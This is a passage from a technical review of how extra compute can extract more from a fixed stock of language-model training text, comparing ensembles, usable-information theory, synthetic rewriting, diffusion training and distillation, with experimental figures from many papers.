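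Training the ten together loses the benefit because, once some of them have learned the wheels, the combination classifies most pictures correctly, so further training does little to teach it the headlights. Kim and colleagues saw the same pattern in text, where ten language models trained together did hardly better than one.

A rival explanation is that each network makes random errors and averaging cancels them. Allen-Zhu and Li give several reasons to doubt this. Their separately trained networks on CIFAR-100 all fitted the training data and differed in test accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point, yet the ensemble was about five points more accurate. This argument is weaker than it looks, since two networks can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. Their tests on artificial data are better evidence that the structure of the data matters. When the data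 had no separate cues, the networks' accuracy varied more, but averaging them generally gave no benefit, even when the team added wrong labels.

Text probably has this structure too. A reader can tell that a story takes place in Victorian London from street names, prices or the way people address each other, and a model that relied on street names would do well only on passages that contained them. The lower loss measured for ensembles of language models fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that averaging cancels random errors. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) notes that the multi-view hypothesis concerns image classification in particular. To distinguish the two explanations for text, researchers would have to check whether some models in an ensemble reliably succeed on a type of passage where others reliably fail.

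This process has the clearest connection to extra compute of the three. Each additional model requires another full training run, and the theory predicts what that run will gain. It also predicts that the gains will end once the ensemble includes all the cues that this kind of network can learn from the text.

### Can processing add information?

There is a mathematical objection to all of this. Let W be the facts about the world, X the text that people wrote about them, and Y a model trained on the text. Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another by their mutual information, I. Since the model learns about the world only through the text, the data processing inequality applies:

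I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Processing the text cannot give the model more information about the world than the text contains. Repeated passes, ensembles and rewritten versions are all forms of processing, so they may seem unable to add anything.

The inequality is a theorem, and the limit it sets is real. If nothing in the text bears on the age of a bridge, no amount of training will reveal it. But the theorem applies to an ideal reader with unlimited computing power, and real learners can be far below the limit. For example, the number 8,051 is the product of two primes, 83 and 97. In the theorem's sense, stating these factors adds no information, because the number already determines them. But finding them takes computation, so a reader with limited computing power can still learn something from being told the answer.

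*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) offers a definition that takes this into account. It counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. If V is the family, the usable information that Z provides about Y is

I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z)

where H_V is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V can reach, first without Z and then with it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of linear predictors, which can only add up weighted evidence. Suppose Z consists of two coin tosses, and Y is whether they differ. Z determines Y completely, but a linear predictor can't use it at all, because neither coin alone favours either answer. If some earlier step compares the coins and passes on the result, the linear predictor gets every case right. Processing has increased the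 usable information from zero to one bit without adding any data.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, extended the idea to whole datasets. For a dataset X and a limit T on computing time, they look for the program P that gives the shortest total description:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is called epiplexity, and it measures the structure that a learner with this much compute can extract. The second measures what still looks random to that learner. An encrypted file looks almost entirely random to anyone without the key, although a reader with unlimited compute could find its structure.

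They tested the definition on cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. A model saw a starting row of 64 cells and had to predict the row after 48 steps. It learned rule 15 almost immediately and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 it kept improving slowly during training, and the epiplexity was high. All the rules are tiny programs, so an ideal learner would find little to learn in any of them, but running rule 54 had created useful structure for a limited learner to learn.

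Something similar to grokking happened in the same experiment. With moderate compute, the best models predicted rule 54 from a growing collection of learned patterns. Beyond a certain amount of compute, a looped model suddenly did better, and the extracted program became shorter. Finzi and colleagues think the model had probably learned to apply the rule itself, one step at a time. They consider this unusual and expect that more compute will normally reveal more structure in natural data, not less.

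High epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is useful. Finzi and colleagues found higher epiplexity when they trained models on chess games with the final position placed before the moves, an order that is harder to predict. These models judged positions better after further training but did no better on chess puzzles. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) found that choosing training data for high epiplexity improved performance on other tasks. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which trains models on the output of computer-generated programs before they see any text, found a similar relationship across broad types of program. The relationship was less reliable within a single search for better programs. In two of three searches, the final program beat an earlier one that had higher epiplexity. Both papers' results concern which data to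 choose, and they don't show how much more a model could learn from data the developer already has if it were given extra compute.

On that subject, the theory supports the improvement view up to a point. Finzi and colleagues argue that epiplexity typically rises with compute, but that for a fixed dataset it approaches a ceiling. They derive the ceiling from Hoffmann's formula. In the notation used here, with U tokens of text, it is

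S_max = β / (1 − β) × B × U^(1−β)

For 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 90 gigabytes of structure with the 2022 constants and about 50 with the 2024 refit. That is 1% to 2% of the total information in the text, and the rest is detail that no model of this kind could predict. Doubling the text would raise this limit by 55% to 65%, while more compute can only bring a model closer to it.

These figures, like the loss floors in Hoffmann's formula, leave out anything that strong weight decay, ensembles or grokking might extract from tokens already used in training. The theory counters the claim that extra compute can't help in principle, but the true ceiling for a given text, like L\*(U), is still unknown.

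## Rewriting the text and changing the training task

A language model trained on "A is B" can still fail when asked what B is. A developer with spare compute could have a model write "B is A" and then train on that as well. Most of the compute then goes into producing data rather than training the model. The developer could instead leave the text as it is and change the training task, for example by hiding random words and training the model to fill them in.

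Rewriting often breaks the same-data condition, because the rewriting model has usually read far more than the text in front of it.

### Rewriting web pages

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) used Mistral-7B, an openly released model, to rewrite passages from a noisy web dataset called C4. They asked for the same content in other styles, such as that of Wikipedia or a series of questions and answers. They limited the passages to 300 tokens because longer ones often lost information when rewritten. They then trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal parts original and rewritten text.

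A model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 and rewrites of that text averaged 49.4% on eight general tests. A model trained for equally long on the original text alone averaged 47.4%, and doubling the original text to 170 billion tokens did not help (47.3%).

Some of the gain probably came from Mistral's own knowledge. The largest improvement, 6.5 points, was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are true, and Maini and colleagues suspect that Mistral corrected misconceptions as it rewrote. Without that test, the average gain falls from about 2 points to 1.4. To check whether Mistral had added knowledge, the researchers compared 1,000 rewrites with their originals and found them very close in meaning. But a rewrite that corrected a single date would pass that check. The models also became slightly worse at predicting C4, so the rewriting may have helped mainly by making the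 training text more like the test questions.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewriting can lower the loss on the original kind of text. They used 200 million tokens of web text, as in their work on ensembles. Their baseline, a model with 300 million parameters and well-tuned weight decay, reached a loss of 3.55. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of the 164,000 documents as a Wikipedia article up to 32 times, and tuned the mixture of real and generated text. The loss fell with every increase in the number of rewrites and levelled off at about 3.41. The data efficiency was 1.48, on top of the gains from repetition and weight decay.

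Placing all the rewrites of a document one after another, with the original last, raised the data efficiency to 1.64. The rewrites tend to leave out detail, so predicting the full original from them may be harder and more instructive. This arrangement also let the model train on the real text 32 times before overfitting, instead of 16.

Most of the compute in the simpler version went into generating the rewrites. Based on average document lengths, 32 rewrites of every document come to about 3.7 billion tokens. Generating them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, while training the small model on the mixture took about 2 × 10¹⁹.

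Rewriting also adds to the benefit of ensembles. Kim and colleagues estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many 300-million-parameter models would reach a loss of 3.31 with real text only, and at least 0.12 less with any of their kinds of generated text. Training on text that an earlier model of the same kind had written without a source document did not lower the estimated loss.

### Whether the rewriter has to know more

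Llama 3.1 was trained on about 75,000 times as much text as it rewrote here, so the experiment breaks the same-data condition. Kim and colleagues had little choice, because a model trained on 200 million tokens can't follow instructions to rewrite text. They argue that leaked knowledge is not the main cause of the gain, since a student with 1.5 billion parameters gained more from the same generated text than the smaller one. This is weak evidence, because both students had far less knowledge than Llama, and the larger one may have absorbed more of what Llama added.

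An earlier experiment by Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), which Kim and colleagues describe, is more convincing because the same model wrote the rewrites and trained on them. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B further on 1.3 million tokens of articles, then asked it questions about them. Repeating the articles improved accuracy by up to 3.5%. When Llama first wrote 840 million tokens of rewrites and then trained on them, accuracy improved by 16.6%. No stronger model supplied any text, so the gain came from computation, though Llama improved at recalling particular articles and not in general ability.

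The effect of rewriter size also suggests that the gains don't come mainly from leaked facts, because the rewriters that knew the most should then have helped the most. In Kotha's experiment, a rewriter with 1 billion parameters was of no real use and sometimes did harm, while going from 8 to 70 billion brought little further gain. Maini and colleagues got better results from rewriters with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters than from one with 13 billion. Rewriting looks more like a skill that a model either has or lacks.

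A leading developer could therefore probably meet the condition, because its last model, trained on the same text, is already good enough to rewrite it. The instructions and feedback that teach a model to follow requests would still count as extra data, but there is little of that compared with the pretraining text. Developers already train on generated text, and Kim and colleagues list Kimi K2, an openly released Chinese model, among the models trained this way.

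Rewriting can be a good use of compute even when compute is limited. *RePro* (2025) compares two ways to use the same compute and a pool of 72 billion tokens to train models with 1 billion parameters. One was to rewrite text from the pool and train on the result, and the other was to train for four passes on the best 28.8 billion tokens. Rewriting gave better results in all five groups of tests, with a rewriter of only about a billion parameters. However, the rewriter was an existing model with its own training data, so this comparison doesn't meet the same-data condition either.

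### Generating text from related documents

Ordinary pretraining treats each document as separate from the others. A scientific paper and the program that implements it may both be in the dataset, but nothing in the training task asks the model to connect them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, turned such connections into new training text in three steps:

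1. Search the dataset for pairs of documents on related subjects.
2. Take a model already pretrained on that dataset and train it to write the second document of a pair when given the first.
3. Give this "synthesizer" documents from the dataset, collect what it writes, and train a new model on the real and generated text together.

They explain the benefit with a simple model of writing. If two documents d₁ and d₂ both come from an underlying concept c, then

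P(d₂ | d₁) = Σ P(d₂ | c) × P(c | d₁), summed over all concepts c

To predict d₂ well, the synthesizer has to infer the concept behind d₁ and then write a different text about it. For example, given a tutorial on changing blocks in the game Minecraft, it wrote a forum question about removing them.

The synthesizer had 3 billion parameters, the same as the model it helped train, and learned from the same text. Yang's earlier method, synthetic continued pretraining, instead relied on an outside model to generate text about a small collection of documents. The new method still used one outside tool, a small Qwen model that identified related documents. These document matches carry very little information compared with rewritten text, so the new method comes much closer to meeting the same-data condition than the rewriting experiments do.

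Yang's team ran the method at two scales and compared it with repeating the real text 20 times, and with training on mostly or entirely fresh text. All the runs at each scale processed the same number of training tokens. The losses below follow from the perplexities they report on a separate set of web pages:

| | 10 billion unique tokens, 200 billion in training | 50 billion unique tokens, 1 trillion in training |
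|---|---|---|
| Average test score with repetition | 47.7% | 55.4% |
| Gain from generated text | 2.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Gain from fresh text | 5.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Loss with repetition | 1.75 | 1.51 |
| Reduction from generated text | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Reduction from fresh text | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Yang and colleagues emphasize test scores, on which generated text gave 42% of the gain from fresh text at the smaller scale and 48% at the larger. But when the gain is measured by loss, the share falls from about half to about a sixth. They reply that most of their measures had levelled off at the larger scale, and cite a set of hard science questions on which the gain grew from 1.3 to 1.6 points.

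The baseline may also have been too weak. At the smaller scale, it repeated the real text 20 times, while the run with generated text repeated it only 12.5 times. Both used the same training settings, and stronger weight decay might have given the baseline some of the same gain. The comparison also leaves out the compute for pretraining the synthesizer and generating 75 billion tokens, which probably doubled the total. The extra compute matters less to a developer with plenty of compute and no new text.

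### Writing out the reasoning

Authors leave out most of the thinking behind what they write. A textbook may give an equation and then its solution, without the steps in between. Ruan and colleagues (2025) proposed having a model fill in these "latent thoughts", and Kim and colleagues adapted the method to their 200 million tokens. They split each document at up to 32 points and prompted Llama to explain how the text after each point follows from the text before it. Then they inserted the explanations into the documents and trained on the result.

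This gave a data efficiency of 1.80, the best of their methods, and raised the average score on three sets of test questions by 9%, compared with 5% for simple rewriting. Ruan's team had found no improvement in loss when they tried the idea on mathematical web pages.

The 1.80 figure is also the hardest to attribute to compute alone, because Llama is instructed to include "any missing background knowledge", a direct request for outside information. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they are more concerned about this problem here than with rewriting.

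Reinforcement learning is one way to avoid the outside model. The model in training writes a short thought before predicting the next words of an ordinary document, and it is rewarded when the thought makes the real next words more probable. The document provides the reward, so the method adds no graded tasks or expert answers. Kim and colleagues cite work by Zelikman and colleagues (2024), Ruan and colleagues, and Hatamizadeh and colleagues (2026) in which such thoughts provided a useful signal that improved during training. This is some reason to expect a gain without Llama, but not necessarily one of 1.80, which came from a fixed and much more knowledgeable model.

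### When generated text does harm

Generated text contains mistakes that the original does not. In one example from Yang and colleagues, the source is a post about San Diego coffee houses whose author complains that the staff of Café Lestat can't make a good espresso, but one generated version calls the café a stand-out and its baristas amazing. Automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the documents generated from 10 billion tokens and 8.7% of those generated from 50 billion, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The lower rate at 50 billion suggests that errors become less common as the synthesizer learns from more text. The models trained on the generated text still improved, so what they learned from it outweighed the errors, at least on these tests.

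Rare material can also disappear when models train on text written by other models. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a certain village, and a model learns this frequency perfectly. If it writes 1,000 documents, the chance that none of them mentions the village is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, a second model trained only on those documents won't learn about the village, nor will later models trained only on its output, and further rounds remove more rare material. Maini and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2023), who found that models can get worse when each learns from the output of the one before, and Alemohammad and colleagues (2023), who found that generative models can lose much of their variety after more than five such rounds.

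The methods described here avoid most of this risk by running one round and keeping the real text. Both precautions seem to matter. Maini and colleagues found that models trained only on rewrites were much worse at predicting many kinds of text, partly because the rewrites lacked the odd symbols and formatting of real pages. With two rewrites per document, Kim and colleagues got a loss of 3.52 without a separate supply of real text and 3.46 with it, so about 70% of the improvement over the baseline depended on the real text. A developer who planned to gain from repeated rounds of rewriting would be relying on something these experiments did not test.

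### Learning to fill in hidden words

Changing the task avoids the problem of outside knowledge, because the training text stays exactly as people wrote it. The best-studied example is the diffusion language model. For each passage, the training program picks a random fraction r between 0 and 1, hides about that fraction of the tokens, and trains the model to predict them from the visible tokens on both sides. The loss for the passage is

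L = −(1/r) × Σ ln p(hidden token | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden tokens and the factor 1/r makes up for the different numbers of them. To write a new text, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over a series of steps.

An ordinary model makes the same ten predictions each time it trains on a ten-token sentence. A diffusion model can train on that sentence with 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different patterns of hidden and visible tokens, so it takes far longer both to memorize the text and to learn from it.

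In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 ordinary models and 100 diffusion models on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 epochs. On 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 epochs and was still improving. They estimate that repeated text stays nearly as good as fresh text for about 100 epochs of diffusion training, compared with about four for ordinary training.

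They also estimated how much compute diffusion needs to overtake ordinary training on U unique tokens:

C_crit ≈ 190 × U^2.17

For 100 million tokens, this is about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. Ten times as much text requires about 150 times as many. The developer with 200 billion tokens would need 7 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 60,000 times the original compute, an increase that would take about eight years if compute grew fourfold each year.

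That projection may be much too pessimistic. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens, mostly Python code, for about 150 epochs. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on programming tests within 1.5 × 10²² operations, while the formula puts the crossover at 10²⁴ for that much text. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the formula concerns loss on web pages and the experiment measured success at programming.

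Ni's team also varied the amount of unique web text from 0.5 to 96 billion tokens, while keeping the total training tokens at 96 billion. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion, making it about three times as data-efficient. With much more unique text, the ordinary model stayed ahead throughout training. In the team's longest comparison, a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters trained on the same 1 billion tokens 480 times and scored 56% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, while an ordinary model scored 41%.

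Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs at least 100 times as much training compute as an ordinary one to reach its best performance. Running it takes between 16 and 4,700 times as many operations, depending on the length of the text, although many of them can happen in parallel. On the size view, extra training compute should reduce the compute needed to run a model, but diffusion increases it.

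In Ni's experiments, an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters trained for 64 passes over the same 1.5 billion tokens, and its held-out loss began to rise. Yet the gap between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong test answers kept widening. The model had become overconfident, which raises the loss sharply, but it was still getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A rising loss may therefore make repetition look more harmful to a model's abilities than it is.

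### The same comparison with strong weight decay

Both diffusion teams used a weight decay of 0.1, which is far too low for ordinary models that repeat their text many times. The weight-decay experiment by Xu and colleagues, with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, also included diffusion models:

| Weight decay | Ordinary model's loss | Diffusion model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
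| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead disappears, and the ordinary model comes out slightly ahead. That doesn't mean the ordinary model is better, because the diffusion figure is an upper bound on the diffusion model's true loss. The strong setting was also tuned for ordinary training and then reused for diffusion. Results were similarly close for models with 140 and 664 million parameters. Most of the advantage that the earlier papers reported therefore seems to have come from poorly regularized baselines, at least for this amount of text. Nobody has repeated Ni's run on 10 billion tokens with strong weight decay.

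Researchers disagree about why diffusion resists overfitting. Prabhudesai and colleagues attribute it to the model learning to predict tokens in many orders. When they trained ordinary models on 16 different orderings of each passage, the loss came close to diffusion's, but hiding some of the input tokens had not helped. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it to the hidden tokens instead. In its experiments, models that predicted the next token from partly hidden text matched full diffusion almost exactly in both loss and test scores. Ni and colleagues found that hiding 10% of the tokens helped an ordinary model but left it well short of diffusion.

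How much text is hidden, and whether the model also sees clean text, may explain some of the disagreement. Xu and colleagues trained on clean and partly hidden copies together, then looked for the tokens where this had helped most. These were often common words or punctuation marks that followed something unusual, such as a rare name, a mixture of scripts or garbled web text. The model had apparently learned to rely less on the exact preceding words.

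Replacing some of the text with random tokens, an even cruder form of damage, can also help. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) tested this on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. With replacement, the lowest loss of a model with 134 million parameters was 4.84 instead of 4.97, and the model reached it after eight epochs instead of about five. After 32 epochs, its loss was 6.42, compared with 7.80 without replacement. For a model with 336 million parameters, the lowest loss improved only from 4.89 to 4.83. Each result comes from a single run, and both models still overfitted badly, so replacement added at most a few useful epochs.

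## Distillation: moving a large model's gains into a small one

Ensembles take a lot of compute to run, but distillation can avoid most of it. The developer first trains a teacher, which is the best model or ensemble that the text allows, and then trains a smaller student to reproduce the teacher's predictions. In the repetition experiments, no amount of extra training on the text alone made a small model match the best large one. A teacher can narrow that gap, which gives the developer a use for compute that would otherwise sit idle.

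### Copying a model through its text or its probabilities

The simpler method is to have the teacher write. Kim and colleagues distilled their ensembles in three steps:

1. Train the teacher on the real text.
2. Have it generate new text without a prompt, at a temperature of 1, so that its choices of words follow its own probabilities.
3. Train the student from scratch on a mixture of real and generated text.

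The student trains in the ordinary way, by predicting the next token.

The other method uses the teacher's full output. Both models process the same real passage, and at each position the student tries to match the probability that the teacher gives to every token in the vocabulary. The loss at one position is

L = −Σ q(v) × ln p(v), summed over all tokens v

where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. Ordinary training is the special case in which q is 1 for the token that actually comes next and 0 for all the others. Many developers use a weighted average of the ordinary loss and this one.

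Goyal, Lopez-Paz and Ahuja (2025), in *Distilled Pretraining*, explain the advantage with sentences like "I work at", which can continue in many ways. With invented probabilities, the two models might look like this:

| Next word after "I work at a" | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| hospital | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| gym | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| café | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose the real text continues with "hospital". Ordinary training then raises the student's probability for that word above 0.70. Training on the teacher's probabilities instead lowers it towards 0.40 and raises the probabilities of "gym" and "café", all from one sentence. The student's loss against the teacher is 1.52, and the lowest possible loss is 1.28.

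Goyal and colleagues also calculated the size of the advantage in a simplified language where each word depends only on the one before it. Learning from raw text takes about p/ε² times as many examples as learning from a perfect teacher, where p is the number of possible next words and ε is the acceptable error. With 20 possible next words and an error of 0.1, that is 2,000 times as many. The result assumes that the teacher's probabilities are exactly right. A teacher trained on the same text as the student has to estimate them, though its estimates can be more accurate than those from counting because it also draws on similar sentences elsewhere in the text.

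The advantage disappears where only one continuation is correct. After "2 + 3 =", a perfect teacher assigns all its probability to "5", which is the same target the text already provides, and an imperfect teacher assigns a little to wrong answers.

### Eight models compressed into one

Kim and colleagues used eight models with 300 million parameters each as the teacher, all trained on the same 200 million tokens. No outside model took part, so the experiment meets the same-data condition better than most of the work on rewriting. The operations below follow from the number of tokens in each run and include generating the teacher's text:

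| Model | Loss | Operations in total |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters, trained directly | 3.57 | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| The same size, taught by one model of the same design | 3.43 | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| The same size, taught by the ensemble of eight | 3.36 | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| The ensemble itself | 3.32 | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ |

The ensemble's student keeps 83% of the ensemble's gain over direct training and takes an eighth of the ensemble's compute to run. Its loss is below 3.43, the estimated floor for a single model of any size trained directly on this text. On the three sets of fairly easy test questions, it averaged 62.2%, compared with 60.7% for the directly trained model with 1.4 billion parameters. That difference could be chance, but the student is about a fifth of the size.

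Producing this student took about 27 times the compute of training the same model directly, and much of that went into training on generated text. The team generated 10 billion tokens, about fifty times the amount of real text, and the best mixture had nine batches of generated text for every real one. Weight decay could return to the usual 0.1, presumably because a student trained on so much varied text has less opportunity to memorise it. Text generated by the individual members worked better than text generated by the averaged ensemble.

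### A student that beats an identical teacher

The second row of the table is harder to explain. The teacher was a single 300-million-parameter model with a loss of 3.71, one of the slightly overfitted models that Kim and colleagues had trained for ensembles. Its student had the same design and size but reached a loss of 3.43. A better teacher, the directly trained model with a loss of 3.57, produced a student that was no better, at 3.44.

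The real text is essential. In a separate comparison, a student trained on equal parts real and generated text reached 3.44, while one trained for equally long on generated text alone reached 4.07, far worse than its teacher. Perfect imitation would only match the teacher, so any improvement over the teacher must come from combining its output with the real text, or from the effect of imitation on the student's training.

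One explanation comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's theory of separate cues. The student starts from its own random values, so it learns some cues from the real text that the teacher missed, and it learns the teacher's cues from the generated text. It then resembles an ensemble of two models. The numbers fit this explanation quite well, since the 1/K pattern puts the loss of two averaged models of this size at about 3.46 to 3.49. But Goyal and colleagues cite theoretical work by Mobahi and colleagues in which self-distillation helps by limiting overfitting, which would also fit the numbers.

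*Self-Distillation for Data-Scarce Language Model Pretraining*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested the method more widely, with two model sizes and eight levels of data scarcity. Self-distillation beat direct training when there was less text than the compute-optimal amount. It also beat two common defences against overfitting, weight decay and a running average of the model's parameters. The paper recommends training the student on the teacher's unmodified probabilities and using larger models, which can overfit more but use the data more efficiently.

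With more text per parameter, the gain seems small. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to teach another of the same design. Each was trained on 50 billion tokens, slightly more than the compute-optimal amount. The student's perplexity on text like its training data fell by 1%, or about 0.01 in loss. This is not strictly a same-data result, because the two models were trained on partly different passages from one large collection.

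Self-distillation is a particularly clear case for comparing the two views, because the experiment uses no model larger than the final one and no outside text. The extra compute still lowers the loss by 0.14 compared with direct training. A developer limited to small models could therefore train a better small model on the same text.

### A trillion tokens, seen by teacher and student

The largest same-data test of distillation comes from Goyal and colleagues. They trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on a trillion tokens, then trained 1-billion-parameter students on the same tokens, with and without the teacher's probabilities. The distilled student did better on most of the standard tests, which covered common sense, factual questions and school mathematics. The dataset was 5,000 times as large as the one Kim and colleagues used, and the students trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter,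 a ratio typical of overtrained commercial models.

Distillation also made the student worse at using information in its prompt. The student did worse than the model trained without a teacher on questions whose prompts contradicted well-known facts, and on finding a detail buried in a long document. Copying a name from earlier in a text has only one correct continuation, so an imperfect teacher only shifts probability to wrong answers. Leaving out the teacher's probabilities at the 15% of positions where the teacher was most certain recovered part of the lost performance on both tasks.

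The distilled models gained most when they had several attempts at a problem. In a related experiment with 125 billion tokens, distilled and ordinary models did about equally well on school mathematics with one attempt, but with sixteen attempts the distilled model solved 27% of the problems and the ordinary one 23%. The teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on far more text, so the size of that gain is weak evidence about the effect of compute alone. When both models were trained on the same trillion tokens, the distilled student still did better with sixteen attempts on school mathematics and programming.

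Developers already use distillation widely. Goyal and colleagues list Meta's Llama 3.2, Google's Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Maverick as examples, the last of which had the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth as its teacher. Cai, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation*, add a newer example, Muse Glimmer 30B, which is meant to run on users' own devices. These models are poor evidence of what distillation can do when the data stays the same, because according to Goyal and colleagues, the teachers of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 typically trained on much more text than their students. *Distilled Pretraining* could separate the effect of distillation from the effect of the teacher's extra data only because its teacher had no such advantage.

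A student can benefit from extra data used to train its teacher. In *Rec-Distill* (2026), a study of models that recommend products or content, giving only the teacher more data raised the student's improvement from 0.28% to 0.44%.

A teacher helps more when the training text repeats. Cai and colleagues trained students with 135 million parameters on 4.2 billion tokens. When all the tokens were fresh, a teacher lowered the loss from 3.154 to 3.137. When the students instead made 16 passes over 262 million tokens, with stronger weight decay, the teacher lowered the loss from 3.230 to 3.168, a gain more than three times as large. The teacher was a ready-made model trained on other text, so part of the gain may come from information that wasn't in the students' data.

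They also got more out of the same teacher by distorting the input during the first part of training, for instance by blending each pair of neighbouring tokens into one, and having the student match the teacher's predictions for the distorted text. This lowered the loss by about a further 0.02. Without a teacher, the same distortions had little effect or did harm. A teacher can make predictions for any input, including text nobody has written, so the training signals aren't limited to the dataset.

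### What distillation costs

In a simplified form of the accounting used by Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, the total compute is

C = 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. The terms cover training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher.

The developer with 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens and ten times the old compute can just about afford a teacher with 70 billion parameters:

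| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Train the teacher on 200 billion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² |
| Run it over the same tokens | 2.8 × 10²² |
| Train the student with 10 billion parameters | 1.2 × 10²² |
| Total | 1.24 × 10²³ |

Hoffmann's formula gives the teacher a loss of 2.05, compared with 2.13 for the old model. If the student kept 83% of that gain, as in Kim's experiment, its loss would be about 2.07. Training the old model for ten passes over the text would take the same compute. If repeated tokens are worth what Chai and Xiong's results suggest, that would bring its loss to between 2.03 and 2.06, depending on the constants. Repetition therefore looks like a slightly better use of the first tenfold increase in compute for a small model. Distillation becomes more attractive once further passes stop helping.

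Busbridge and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from far more evidence. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. At equal compute, distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's compute or token budget was below a threshold that rises with its size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses, such as teaching several students. When the goal was a single model of a given size and a teacher had to be trained for it, using all the compute to train that model directly always worked at least as well. If the compute budget must also cover running the teacher, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student.

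These comparisons allow the ordinary model to spend its share of the compute on more text. Goyal and colleagues object that developers are heading for a situation where compute per token keeps growing because the text has run out. They add that laboratories can save a teacher's probabilities while they train it, which nearly eliminates the compute needed to run it again. The objection is sound for developers who lack text, though Busbridge's result still applies to those with plenty. When text is short, distillation should be compared with other ways of using the same tokens, such as repetition and strong weight decay. Kim and colleagues made that comparison at 200 million tokens and found that distillation performed best.

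### A teacher can be too strong

Busbridge and colleagues fitted all their results with one formula for the student's loss:

L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, and L̃_S is the loss the student would reach without a teacher. The other letters are fitted constants, which differ from Hoffmann's. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

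Everything after L_T is the gap between the student's loss and the teacher's. The final bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so a student with unlimited size and training text would match its teacher. The two factors in front of it grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's predictions are harder to imitate. With invented numbers, improving a teacher's loss from 2.6 to 2.4 might widen the gap from 0.10 to 0.20, which would still improve the student from 2.70 to 2.60. Improving the teacher again to 2.2 might widen the gap to 0.45, and the student would worsen to 2.65. Researchers call this effect, in which a better teacher produces a worse student, the capacity gap.

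Only the teacher's loss matters in the formula, whether it comes from a large model or from long training. Lu and Liu tested this with 24 teachers and a student with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. The table shows the student's improvement over ordinary training for the four teachers that had trained longest, on 300 billion tokens:

| Teacher's parameters | Reduction in perplexity | Relative gain on 15 sets of test questions |
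|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 3.3% | 4.3% |
| 3.8 billion | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| 8 billion | 4.0% | 2.8% |

The teacher's loss predicted the student's improvement on text like the training data, at least when the student relied heavily on the teacher, but not on test questions, where the student improved most with a teacher its own size. This reversal is small. The student scored about 40% without a teacher, so the difference between relative gains of 4.3% and 2.8% is only about 0.6 percentage points, and Lu and Liu describe their test scores as noisy. There is better evidence that the student's gains level off as teachers get stronger than that they decline. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also found a limit to how strong a teacher can usefully be when the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it.

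Weak teachers could also help if they had little weight in the student's training. A teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, was worse than the student in every respect, but it raised the student's test scores by 1.3%, though it made the student slightly worse at predicting text like its training data.

The capacity gap limits how much of a frontier model's improvement a single distillation step can transfer to a small model. If a laboratory's best model keeps improving while its small models stay the same size, the small ones may at some point stop benefiting. Progress would then appear to have ended to anyone looking only at the small models.

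### What the size view still has to show

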